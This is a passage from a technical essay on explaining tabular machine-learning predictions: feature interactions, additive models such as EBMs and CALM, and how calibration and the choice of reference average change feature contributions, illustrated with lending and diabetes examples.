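Users should check the package's output on a simple model before doing this subtraction. For an ordinary rule, the code stores the patient's probability as the prediction and the group average as the base, but for a conjunctive rule it swaps them. The joint weight comes from a separate module, so its sign convention isn't visible in this file. The file also doesn't show which side of the cut-off the stored values come from. According to the published description, new copies come from "applying the already established feature rule conditions", which could mean values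 that meet the conditions instead of values that break them. In that case the rule would compare the patient with similar patients and wouldn't measure a joint contribution in the sense above. Testing an AND model with two numerical features and known outputs would settle both points, because the joint contribution should be +0.8.

### Interactions that conjunctive rules can miss

Conjunctive rules are optional. When they are used, the package by default combines only pairs of features, and at least one feature in each pair must be among the five with the largest contributions. This covers 25 of the 28 possible pairs when there are eight features, but only 175 of 703 when there are 38.

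This search works well for interactions like the one in the AND model, where both features have large contributions, but it doesn't work for the OR model. The code creates no rule for a feature whose group average equals the patient's probability, and it builds conjunctive rules only from features that have a rule. In the OR model, both contributions are exactly zero, so neither feature gets a rule and the package never tests the pair. In the version with a short job history, only the job history gets a rule, so the package has nothing to combine it with.

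Conjunctive rules help with double counting, but they miss the clearest cases of hidden reasons. Two features that each have a tiny contribution do get rules, but in a data set with many features, neither may reach the top five. Raising that limit would solve this problem but require more predictions. It still wouldn't include a feature whose contribution is exactly zero, and such zeros may be fairly common because the calibrator is a step function.

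Löfström and colleagues describe conjunctive rules as well calibrated, but they also warn that the intervals for feature rules may lack the calibrator's guarantees because the altered copies are artificial. Copies with two or three changed features are even more artificial, and Decker and colleagues found that calibration error tended to grow with the number of changes. Joint contributions are therefore probably less reliable than single ones, and an interaction calculated from three contributions includes the errors of all three.

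The fast version has no conjunctive rules, which Löfström and colleagues list as one of its differences from the standard method. In the current package, requesting them produces a warning and leaves the explanation unchanged. Since the fast version fits a separate calibrator for each altered feature, supporting pairs the same way would require 28 more calibrators for eight features and 703 more for 38.

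### Can people read joint terms?

The obvious objection to showing interactions separately is that a doctor with a few minutes per patient won't read 36 entries, let alone 255. Butler and colleagues found that explanations of movie reviews and image captions could keep their full faithfulness with about 200 terms. That is few for a review of 256 to 512 words, but it is still a lot to read.

Joint terms are also harder to understand one at a time. A contribution of 0.11 for glucose at least seems to be about glucose. An interaction of −0.04 between glucose and age means that the two together raise the probability by 0.04 less than the sum of their separate effects, so the reader has to keep those effects in mind. In the OR model, the complete list is 0.8, 0.8 and −0.8, which is a roundabout way to say that either feature is enough. The number of terms also depends on the notation. The AND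 model needs one term when written with m(S), but three Fourier coefficients, not counting the constant.

There is little evidence about how people handle such lists. The SPEX experiments compared interactions with human judgement on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Annotators had marked the sentences needed for each answer, and the top interactions tended to contain those sentences. This shows that the method finds relevant sentences, but not that reading the interactions helps people understand the model better.

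*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) makes a related criticism. It credits SPEX with testing the right kind of reasoning on HotpotQA, but finds a "persistent semantic gap" between its output and human concepts. The annotations are a flat set, while SPEX produces logical combinations, so it isn't clear that the two are compatible. This is a good point, because annotators would mark the same two sentences whether the model needs both or could answer from either one. A high score against the annotations therefore can't confirm the AND or OR structure, which was the reason for listing interactions.

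A shorter list with only the largest interactions is a sensible compromise, and iBreakDown and conjunctive rules are both designed to produce one. But the method has to search for interactions before leaving anything out. If it considers only features that look important by themselves, it will miss the interactions that the reader most needs to see.

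## The view that only a model built as a sum can be read as one

To avoid the trouble that interactions cause, some researchers want people to train models that are sums, instead of estimating contributions for models that aren't. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that SHAP estimates contributions after the fact, while an additive model produces its prediction by adding up its contributions. An additive model's list of contributions is therefore its own calculation.

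### One curve per feature

A generalized additive model (GAM) has a separate curve for each feature. For a yes/no outcome, it usually computes

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve learned from the data. The curves can have any shape, but the one for glucose depends only on glucose.

Suppose a GAM has a constant of −0.60, and the curves give one patient +1.35 for glucose, −0.25 for age and −0.10 for pregnancies. The sum is 0.40, which corresponds to a probability of 0.60. A doctor could check this by hand.

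The split between the curves and the constant needs a convention, because adding 1 to the whole glucose curve and subtracting 1 from the constant changes no prediction. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) describes the usual convention of making each curve average zero over the population. If replacement values come from the same population, the leave-one-out contribution, the add-one contribution and the Shapley value of glucose are then all 1.35. They must be equal because the model has no interactions. This also makes additive models useful for testing explanation methods.

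This holds only for log-odds. Removing the 1.35 lowers this patient's probability from 0.60 to 0.28, but it would lower a probability of 0.95 only to 0.83. So the effect on the probability still depends on the other features, and a calibrator can add further interactions.

Readable curves help people find faults. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) mentions a GAM that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, which a doctor would immediately question. But curves that describe the model exactly can still misrepresent the data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that different algorithms for training GAMs gave different insights.

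### Explainable boosting machines and pairwise terms

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM made from boosted trees, and *InterpretML* (2019) describes how it learns its curves:

1. Fit a small tree to the model's current errors using only the first feature, and add a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve.
2. Do the same for each of the other features in turn.
3. Repeat the whole cycle many times. The steps are so small that the order of the features doesn't matter.

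Each tree uses one feature, so the trees for glucose add up to one step-shaped curve. EBMs also average over models trained on different samples of the data. According to *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023), this makes the curves smoother and provides confidence intervals for them.

A GAM can't represent an interaction between features on the scale where it adds their contributions. The GA²M extension adds terms for a limited number of feature pairs, and people can view each term as a heat map. EBMs can find useful pairs automatically.

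Pairs of features matter a lot for some data and hardly at all for others. In Koike's tests, adding pairs to an EBM cut the error in predicting hourly bike rentals from 99.8 to 49.4. On a large diabetes survey, adding them raised the AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) only from 0.829 to 0.831.

Koike also argues that the heat maps are often too irregular to compare with expert knowledge. BAM, Koike's model, restricts each map to a single smooth hill or valley. Its error on the bike data was 66.0, so the simpler maps reduce accuracy somewhat.

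### What counts as a pairwise term?

Adding pairs brings back the question of which feature gets the credit. The AND lending model, for example, can be written in several ways. These are the parts for an applicant with both a missed payment and a low income:

| Way of writing the AND model | Constant | Missed payment | Low income | Joint term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint term only if both are present | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
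| Joint term if at least one is present | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| Every part averages zero | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

All three give every applicant the same probability, but they seem to tell different stories about the model.

Lengerich and colleagues recommend a convention called the functional ANOVA, which is the third row if all four combinations of the features are equally common. A joint term may contain only what the single-feature terms can't express, so each row and column of its table must average zero over the data. Their algorithm, which they call purification, starts from any version of the model:

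1. Find the average of each row in the joint table, subtract it from the row and add it to the first feature's curve.
2. Do the same with the columns and the second feature.
3. Repeat until every average is zero, then move the average of each curve into the constant.

In the AND model, the joint term is +0.2 when the two features match (both present or both absent) and −0.2 when they differ. In the OR model, the single-feature terms are the same and the joint term has the opposite sign.

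The result depends on how common each combination is. If only 10% of applicants had missed a payment and, independently, 10% had a low income, the third row would be 0.108, 0.072, 0.072 and 0.648. The lending model would be the same, but most of the credit would go to the joint term.

### Locally additive models

Purification leaves a joint term that belongs to two features. In February 2026, *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* proposed the conditionally additive local model (CALM), which avoids joint terms.

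The paper includes a proof that a model with true pairwise terms can't be a sum of one-feature functions. For example, if the AND model were such a sum, clearing a missed payment would change the output by the same amount at every income, but it changes the output only if income is low. The same argument works for any pairwise term that isn't itself a sum of two one-feature functions.

Methods such as Shapley values can still give each feature one number, but that number has to depend on other features too. There are many ways to assign the numbers, including giving all of a joint term to either of its features.

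CALM lets a feature have several curves and uses simple conditions on the other features to choose between them. In the bike data, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, it adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. The training procedure finds the conditions like this:

1. Train an unrestricted model, by default XGBoost.
2. Vary one feature in many records and measure how much the model's response differs between records. A large spread means that the feature interacts with others.
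3. For features with at least the median spread, split the records on the other features to make the responses within each group more alike. A split has to reduce the spread by at least 5%. The default is two levels of splits, which allows four curves per feature and interactions among three features.
4. Keep a feature's splits only if they explain at least one more percentage point of the variation in XGBoost's predictions.
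5. Fit a curve for each group to the real outcomes. XGBoost plays no part in the final predictions.

The fourth step removes duplicates. If the hour interacts with the working day, both features show a large spread, but splitting one of them is enough.

A change in one feature can also switch another feature to a different curve. Temperature has one curve for hours up to 6 am and another from 7 am, so moving the hour from 6 to 7 also changes temperature's contribution. In one fitted model, this switch and a similar one for the year added 36 to 334 rentals to the change shown by the hour's own curve. CALM draws a dotted line at points where a switch happens, and a feature's own curve doesn't give the full effect of a change that crosses one.

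### Credit can still move between features

CALM's convention is that each feature's contributions must average zero over the data, counting all its curves together. This doesn't settle who gets the credit. If the four combinations in the AND model are equally common, all of these versions satisfy the convention and make identical predictions:

| Version of the AND model | Constant | Missed payment | Low income | Total |
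|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment has two curves, chosen by income | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Same, but income also has an effect of its own | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Income has two curves, chosen by missed payment | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A lender using the first version would give the missed payment as the only reason for a refusal, although the low income was just as necessary. The only sign of this omission would be the dotted line for income.

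CALM's developers acknowledge that constants can move between features in this way. They claim only that people can read the contributions off the fitted model, whereas a GA²M needs an extra rule to divide its pairwise terms between features. That is true, but training then determines the division, and retraining might change it. When they retrained CALM on five overlapping parts of each data set, all five versions had the same splits for 71% of the features.

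They also asked 25 people how a change in the hour would affect predicted bike rentals. Participants answered 54% of the questions correctly with CALM's curves and 34% with a GA²M's curve and heat maps. But CALM always came first and had a warm-up exercise, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Even 54% is low for a model meant to be easy to read.

### How much accuracy does additivity cost?

CALM's developers tested it on 24 data sets and counted a difference only if it was larger than the variation between test runs. CALM beat an EBM without pairs on 11 data sets and tied on 13. Against an EBM with pairs, it won once, tied 12 times and lost 11 times. These are the errors on five of the 14 regression data sets:

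| Data set | EBM without pairs | CALM | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 100.2 | 62.4 | 54.8 | 39.4 |
| Airfoil noise | 4.54 | 3.05 | 2.05 | 1.54 |
| Parkinson's motor symptoms | 4.11 | 2.12 | 2.57 | 1.44 |
| Wine quality | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

XGBoost beat the EBM without pairs on 12 of the 14 regression data sets but only 5 of the 10 classification data sets. Where there was a gap, CALM typically closed about a third of it. The paper calls CALM "broadly comparable" to GA²Ms, which is fair for classification but generous for regression, where the EBM with pairs did better on 8 of the 14 data sets.

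Larger comparisons better show how much accuracy is generally lost by using an additive model. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by Elo rating, as in chess, on 51 data sets selected from 1,053 candidates. A 400-point lead means about 10 wins for every loss. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a recent version of the full ranking. The third column here is calculated from the ratings. The last column shows what *TabPFN-3* (2026) calls improvability, the average percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the listed model's.

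| Model | Elo | Expected share of wins against the EBM | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |
| EBM | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 65% | 17.8% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,410 | 71% | 17.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |

All except Kumo-Tabular are tuned and combine several versions of the model. With default settings, the EBM's rating is 1,191, between LightGBM at 1,184 and XGBoost at 1,209.

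Additive models therefore predict only slightly worse than boosted trees, but much worse than the best tabular foundation models. Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained on many other tables. They use a new table's labelled rows as context instead of training on them. The case for additive models was stronger when boosted trees were the main alternative.

The gap is small in some cases. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM and XGBoost both scored 0.8430, while the foundation model TabICL scored 0.8440. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, and TabICL took 19 minutes. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), a review of 143 papers covering 430 data sets, found that neither GAMs nor neural networks consistently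 performed better.

In *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues tested a model with pairwise terms on 300 data sets. Without tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 models in regression and 7th of 32 in classification. A model with only single-feature terms did worse, and adding three-way terms didn't seem to help in early experiments. However, the pairwise model includes every possible pair, so 38 features would mean 703 heat maps.

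They also removed whole regions from the training data and tested the models on those regions. The pairwise model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 data sets. Its average advantage in R² was 0.25, but two data sets account for much of that, and the median was 0.12.

### When an additive model isn't an option

The main reply is that some tasks need interactions among many features. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that GAMs compete well on tabular data, especially small data sets, but lose accuracy when high-order interactions dominate. The Parkinson's data may be an example, because XGBoost's error was 1.44 and the EBM's was 2.57 even with pairwise interactions.

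In an extreme case, the outcome depends on whether an odd number of three conditions hold. If all eight combinations are equally common, knowing one or two of the conditions doesn't help predict the outcome, so a GA²M can do no better than predict the average. CALM could represent this rule with two levels of splits, but its training procedure wouldn't find it because the first split doesn't reduce the spread.

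Additive models also need features that mean something individually. A doctor would learn nothing from a curve for one pixel of an X-ray, for example. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) claims that GA²Ms match less readable models, but limits this claim to problems with a moderate number of meaningful features.

An additive model is a sensible first model to try for new projects on ordinary tabular data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and using GAMs as a step towards complex ones. If the complex model is only slightly more accurate, the lender or hospital can decide whether the extra accuracy justifies relying on an estimated explanation.

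Many people can't choose an additive model. A bank may buy its credit scores from another company, and a hospital may have approval for only one version of a model. An applicant who was refused last month needs an explanation of the model used in that decision. An additive model could be trained to imitate it, and the contributions would be exact for the copy, but they would be only as faithful to the original as the copy is.

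## Whether the explanation follows the original model or the calibrated one

The additive models in the last section add up their terms in log-odds, but doctors and lenders usually read a probability, which a calibrator may have adjusted. Calibrated Explanations breaks down this calibrated probability. Someone who wants to know how the classifier itself works would break down its raw score instead. The two breakdowns can differ on which features matter, whether they interact, and even whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

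### Interactions depend on the scale

Suppose a classifier has two yes/no features, a and b, and computes

log-odds = −1 + 2a + 2b.

Each feature adds 2 whatever the other one is, so there is no interaction in log-odds. The probabilities are 0.269 with neither feature, 0.731 with one and 0.953 with both. One feature raises the probability by 0.462, but adding the other raises it by only 0.222 more. The interaction in probability is

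0.953 − 0.731 − 0.731 + 0.269 = −0.24.

Changing only the constant can remove this interaction or reverse it:

| Log-odds | Neither | One | Both | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 + 2a + 2b | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | −0.24 |
| −2 + 2a + 2b | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| −3 + 2a + 2b | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | +0.24 |

The features have the same log-odds effects in all three rows. A classifier trained on data with too many positive cases might need a calibrator that lowers every log-odds by 2. That correction would turn the top row into the bottom one, so two features that seemed to overlap would seem to reinforce each other.

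Other interactions exist on every scale. In the OR lending model, the probability is 0.9 with either one feature or both. Transforming the probabilities keeps equal values equal, so the second feature still adds nothing after the first. Similarly, the first feature adds nothing in the AND model, where the probability is 0.1 with one feature or none.

*Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) uses this distinction to repair Shapley values. Its method looks for an increasing curve T that brings the transformed value of a group of features as close as possible to the sum of its members' transformed values. It fits T with the same merging algorithm that fits isotonic calibrators, but here the aim is to remove interactions. A suitable T exists for the three classifiers in the table, because it only has to convert probabilities back to log-odds. No strictly increasing T would work for the AND and OR models.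 The method measures feature importance for a model as a whole, so it doesn't directly correct the list for one patient.

### Averages depend on the scale too

A contribution is a difference from an average, and averaging log-odds gives a different result from averaging probabilities. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of two equally likely log-odds, 0 and 4. Their average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the corresponding probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, average 0.74.

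Suppose these are the two alternatives for some feature, and the actual case has log-odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.82. The feature's contribution is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 in log-odds and 0.82 − 0.74 = +0.08 in probability. Both are correct, even though the first counts against the positive class and the second towards it.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found similar disagreements for simple models whose log-odds are additive. Shapley values for the log-odds, the probability and the yes/no decision could differ in a feature's sign and in which feature was most important.

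Strangely, their formulas can give features nonzero contributions to the probability even for a person who is average on every feature. Suppose the log-odds are 1 + x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ have means of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. If both features equal 0, they each contribute 0 to the log-odds, but they contribute about 0.07 and 0.02 to the probability.

This happens because probabilities flatten out as they approach 1. If the first feature is unknown, the log-odds could easily be anywhere from −3 to 5, and the low values reduce the average probability by more than the high values raise it. Learning that the feature has its average value rules out both extremes, so the probability rises. So part of a feature's contribution to a probability can come from removing uncertainty rather than from the feature being high or low.

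The choice of scale can also affect how features rank over many cases. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) includes an example in which the order of the most important features differs between a model's log-odds and its probability.

### Did the scale cause the benchmark's false alarms?

The conversion from log-odds to probability might explain why Gosiewska and Biecek found interactions in boosted models with depth-1 trees, which should have none. This is an inference, because they don't report which scale they used for these models.

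The effect can be large enough for iBreakDown to select a pair, which requires an interaction at least as large as both separate effects. The classifier with log-odds of −1 + 2a + 2b doesn't meet this requirement, because its interaction of 0.24 is smaller than the separate effects of 0.46. But with log-odds of −6 + 3a + 3b, the probability is 0.002 with neither feature, 0.047 with one and 0.5 with both. Each feature adds only 0.045 alone, while the interaction is 0.41. False alarms of this kind are most likely when the probability starts close to 0 and several features raise it.

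The results for individual data sets fit this idea only partly. These four data sets account for almost all the false alarms, and the table shows how many of the 50 explanations contained an interaction:

| Data set | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Breast cancer | 42 | 49 | 50 |
| Electricity | 50 | 2 | 3 |
| Spam e-mail | 50 | 0 | 2 |

The bank and breast cancer results are what we would expect from an effect of scale, because models of every depth convert log-odds to probabilities in the same way. The electricity and spam results probably have another explanation, such as rounding errors, because deeper trees shouldn't make interactions caused by the scale disappear. Explaining the depth-1 models again in log-odds would be an easy check, since any interaction caused by the scale would vanish.

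### Calibrators that keep the same reasons

The effect of a calibrator depends on its shape. In the simplest case, it is linear in log-odds:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the constant a cancels from every contribution, and b multiplies them all. The additive model in the last section gave one patient contributions of +1.35 for glucose, −0.25 for age and −0.10 for pregnancies. If b is 0.6, these become +0.81, −0.15 and −0.06. Glucose is still the main reason, and its share of the total is the same.

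Platt scaling has this form when applied to log-odds, and so does temperature scaling for two classes. With these calibrators, it matters little whether the explanation follows the original model or the calibrated one, as long as the explanation stays in log-odds and the comparison cases stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov compare declined applicants with people who narrowly passed. They define "narrowly" as a fixed distance in calibrated log-odds, so recalibration could still change who belongs to that group.

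### Flat steps

Isotonic calibrators, including Venn-Abers, aren't linear on any of these scales. For example, one step might map all raw scores from 0.50 to 0.70 to a calibrated probability of 0.60, and the next step might map higher scores to 0.75.

- One patient has a raw score of 0.68, which falls to 0.53 with lower glucose. Glucose contributes 0.15 to the raw score but nothing to the calibrated probability.
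- Another patient has a raw score of 0.71, which falls to 0.69 with lower blood pressure. Blood pressure contributes only 0.02 to the raw score but 0.15 to the calibrated probability.

With Venn-Abers, the first contribution would be close to zero instead of exactly zero, because the method refits the curve for each copy of the patient and the curve's height can vary slightly within a step.

A step can also create the AND and OR models from a classifier without interactions. Suppose a missed payment and a low income each add 0.3 to a raw score that starts at 0.2, and the calibrator has a single jump from 0.1 to 0.9:

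| | Neither | One | Both | Leave-one-out contribution of each, with both present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Calibrated, with the jump at 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Calibrated, with the jump at 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The same classifier can thus produce double counting or hidden reasons, depending on where the calibrator's output jumps. The effect is milder for most calibrators because they have more than two steps, but one fitted on a small calibration set may have only a few.

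A yes/no decision is the extreme case, with one jump from 0 to 1. In Kumar and Chandran's two-feature models, both Shapley values jump by 0.5 when an applicant crosses the decision threshold, even if only a tiny change moved the applicant across.

The zeros can be correct. Isotonic regression creates a step where, in the calibration data, higher scores didn't reliably go with more positive cases. If 60% of patients have diabetes at every raw score from 0.50 to 0.70, then moving from 0.53 to 0.68 doesn't indicate a higher risk. Glucose changed the classifier's score, but in that range the change doesn't help predict diabetes. With thousands of calibration cases, this is a good reason to report a contribution of zero. With only 50, the step might be wide because of chance, and the zero would then hide an effect that matters.

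### When a contribution changes sign

Calibration can also reverse a contribution. Suppose a lender's model includes whether an applicant rents, owns or lives with family. An applicant who rents has a raw default score of 0.5. The score would be 0.4 if the applicant owned a home and 0.7 if they lived with family.

| | Renting (actual) | Owning | Living with family | Average of alternatives | Contribution |
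|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Calibrated probability | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | +0.15 |

The order of the three options is the same in both rows, but the calibrator quadrupled the gap between renting and owning and halved the gap between renting and living with family. Renting therefore lowers the raw score relative to the average but raises the calibrated probability.

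Calibration can reverse the sign of a contribution only if some alternatives score higher than the actual case and others score lower. If they all score lower, no increasing calibrator can give any of them a higher probability than the actual case, so the contribution can't become negative. A yes/no feature has only one alternative, so calibration can reduce its contribution to zero but never reverse it. For a numerical feature, Calibrated Explanations takes all three replacement values from one side of the cut-off. Their scores will usually be all above or all below the actual case's score, unless the model's score both rises and falls as the feature increases. Reversals are therefore most likely for categorical features with three or more options.

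By a similar argument, if two yes/no features both raise a score, the one that raises it more can't rank lower after calibration, although the two can become tied. If all of a lender's features are of this type, the original and calibrated models give the same ranking of reasons for a refusal, apart from ties. The ranking can change when one feature raises the score and another lowers it, or when a feature has more than two possible values.

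### Information-preserving calibration

Decker and colleagues recognise that a calibrator could distort the model that an explanation is supposed to describe. They therefore require calibration to be information-preserving, which means that the calibrated output must carry as much information about the outcome as the original output. They prove that any strictly increasing map has this property. Anyone who knows the map can reverse it to recover the original score.

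A flat step can't be reversed because it gives different raw scores the same probability. Suppose two raw scores are equally common, and 50% of cases with the lower score are positive, compared with 70% of cases with the higher one. A calibrator that maps both scores to 60% loses about 0.03 bits of information about the outcome per case. It would lose none if both groups had a positive rate of 60%. So a strictly increasing map is sufficient to preserve this information, but not always necessary. Decker and colleagues mention versions of isotonic regression without flat steps as an alternative, which would avoid the zeros that steps cause.

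An information-preserving calibrator can still reverse the sign of a contribution, as the one in the housing example does. It maps 0.4 to 0.1, 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.7 to 0.6. Because this mapping is strictly increasing, it preserves the score's information about the outcome. But it changes the distances between scores, and contributions depend on those distances.

An earlier version of the work, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, argues that temperature scaling doesn't change the behaviour people want to explain, because the predicted class stays the same. Checking that the class stays the same is too weak a test for a method that explains probabilities. A calibrator could lower a probability from 0.95 to 0.55 and change every contribution without changing the predicted class.

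### ReCalX

As described earlier, Decker and colleagues found that ordinary temperature scaling often makes tabular models worse calibrated on altered inputs. Their alternative, ReCalX, uses a different temperature depending on how much of the input has changed:

1. Take some labelled cases that weren't used for training. They used 200.
2. Divide the possible shares of altered features into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For each bin, make ten altered copies of every case.
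3. Find the temperature for each bin that gives the lowest log loss on these copies, using the true labels.
4. When computing an explanation, divide the network's outputs for each altered input by the temperature for its bin.

The table shows the largest calibration error across all levels of alteration, measured as the extra log loss that miscalibration causes. The "ResNet" is a version of that network for tabular data.

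| Network and data set | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | ReCalX | Reduction from uncalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, electricity | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.016 | 89% |
| Standard network, forest cover | 0.080 | 0.112 | 0.006 | 92% |
| Standard network, credit | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 | 89% |
| Standard network, Pol | 0.674 | 0.652 | 0.168 | 75% |
| ResNet, electricity | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.005 | 59% |
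| ResNet, forest cover | 0.096 | 0.141 | 0.008 | 92% |
| ResNet, credit | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 | 7% |
| ResNet, Pol | 0.863 | 1.017 | 0.091 | 90% |

ReCalX had the lowest error in every row, though it barely helped in one. Temperature scaling did better on images than on tabular data, reducing the largest error in six of eight image tests, so its failure on tabular data isn't a general rule.

### Does better calibration give better explanations?

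Decker and colleagues also tested whether ReCalX identifies more useful features. They ranked features by their Shapley values over 1,000 cases, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the network. On the electricity data, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original ranking. On other data sets, ReCalX's ranking also led to a larger increase in loss wherever the two rankings differed.

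So the calibrated ranking was better at finding features that help predict the outcome. This doesn't show that it described the original network better, because the loss came from newly trained networks. If the original network ignored a useful feature, a faithful explanation should rank that feature low, and it would score worse on this test as a result.

The image experiments in the earlier version have a similar limitation. With ReCalX, Shapley values more closely matched the parts of an image that people consider important. For one network, the correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240. But if a network recognises cows by the grass around them, an explanation that highlights the cow will match people's judgment even though it is wrong about the network.

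The bound for individual explanations is too loose to show whether they follow the original model or the calibrated one, and its square-root term doesn't shrink with more data or better calibration. Even with no calibration error, the bound would limit the typical difference per feature to 0.1 with only about 0.001% confidence.

ReCalX can also give a contribution to a feature that the model never uses, because its temperature depends on how many features were altered and not on which ones. With eight features and ten bins, the original case is in the 0–10% bin, while a copy with one altered feature (12.5%) is in the next. Suppose the temperatures for these bins are 1 and 1.25, and the model's log-odds are 1.0. Altering an unused feature leaves the log-odds at 1.0, but the higher temperature lowers the calibrated probability from 0.73 to 0.69, so the feature gets a leave-one-out contribution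 of 0.04. Standard Calibrated Explanations avoids this by using one calibrator for both the case and its copies.

Calibration error tends to grow as more features change, which is a reason to change them one at a time. With eight features, a leave-one-out contribution needs copies with only one altered feature. An add-one contribution needs copies with seven or eight altered features, and Shapley values use every number in between. Leave-one-out contributions should therefore be affected least. However, one image network had its largest calibration errors when only a small part of the image was altered.

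### Which number to explain

Löfström and colleagues argue that contributions should match the probability estimates, and that those estimates should match reality. The strongest reason to agree is that people act on the calibrated probability. A doctor who sees 0.60 wants to know why it isn't 0.30, and a breakdown of a raw score of 0.95 the doctor never sees doesn't explain that. The calibrator is also part of the system the hospital uses. If "the model" means the whole system, the calibrated contributions describe it correctly, while the raw ones describe only a component.

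The opposing argument is that the calibrator doesn't use the features. Everything the system has learned about glucose or income is in the classifier, and a flat step in the calibrator can hide it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's classifier uses postcodes. For an applicant in the middle of a wide step, the postcode's calibrated contribution could be zero even if it moved the raw score by 0.15. The postcode could still count against another applicant near the edge of the step. The auditor should therefore look at raw scores, as should a developer looking for a fault in the classifier. A new calibration set can also change the calibrated contributions when the classifier hasn't changed.

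The choice is less clear when a lender refuses credit. Sudjianto and Burakov note that under US rules, the reasons must relate to factors "actually considered or scored". An increasing calibrator may give two applicants the same probability, but it never reverses their order. If a lender refuses everyone above a certain calibrated probability, some cut-off on the raw score would refuse exactly the same people. The raw score is therefore enough to explain who was refused, and using it avoids reasons that disappear where the calibrator is flat. If the lender also uses the probability to set an interest rate, contributions to the calibrated probability are more relevant to the rate.

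The choice may matter less for general rankings than for single predictions. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that adding synthetic cases of the rarer class to German credit data damaged a boosted model's calibration but hardly changed the ranking of features by average Shapley value. The rank correlation between the models trained with and without the synthetic cases was 0.96. This suggests that a model can learn much the same structure even when its probabilities are wrong, and that a later correction can repair the probabilities. But this is one data set, and averages can stay the same while contributions for individual applicants change size or sign.

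Calibrated Explanations could show both the raw and the calibrated contributions without extra predictions, because the software already computes a raw score for each altered copy before calibrating it. The calibrated contribution is the better default for someone deciding how to act on a probability of 0.60. If the raw contribution is large and the calibrated one is near zero, the reader would know that the classifier used the feature but the calibrator removed its effect. If the signs differ, the average obscures differences between the alternative values, and the reader should look at the probability for each value instead.

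## Which group average a contribution is measured against

Whether an explanation uses the raw score or the calibrated probability, a contribution is the difference between the model's output for the actual case and an average output over other values of the feature. Whoever produces the explanation has to choose which values to include in that average and how to weight them. Several choices are reasonable, and the choice can change whether a feature appears to have raised or lowered the prediction.

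### One applicant, four references

Suppose a loan applicant missed two payments in the past two years, and a lender's model gives them a calibrated default probability of 0.30. The first table shows the probability the model would give the same applicant with other numbers of missed payments, and how common each number is. All the figures are invented.

| Missed payments | 0 | 1 | 2 (actual) | 3 | 4 |
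|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probability of default | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Share of all applicants | 70% | 15% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Share of applicants who just passed | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Here is the contribution of the missed payments against four different references:

| Reference | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Every other value, counted equally | 0.35 | −0.05 |
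| Values beyond the nearest cut-off, at 1.5 | 0.10 | +0.20 |
| All applicants | 0.16 | +0.14 |
| Applicants who just passed | 0.20 | +0.10 |

In the first row, two missed payments seem to count in the applicant's favour, because the average gives four missed payments as much weight as none. In the second row, most applicants below the cut-off have no missed payments, so all three percentiles are zero. If the cut-off were 2.5, the replacement values would be 3, 3 and 4, and the contribution would be −0.22.

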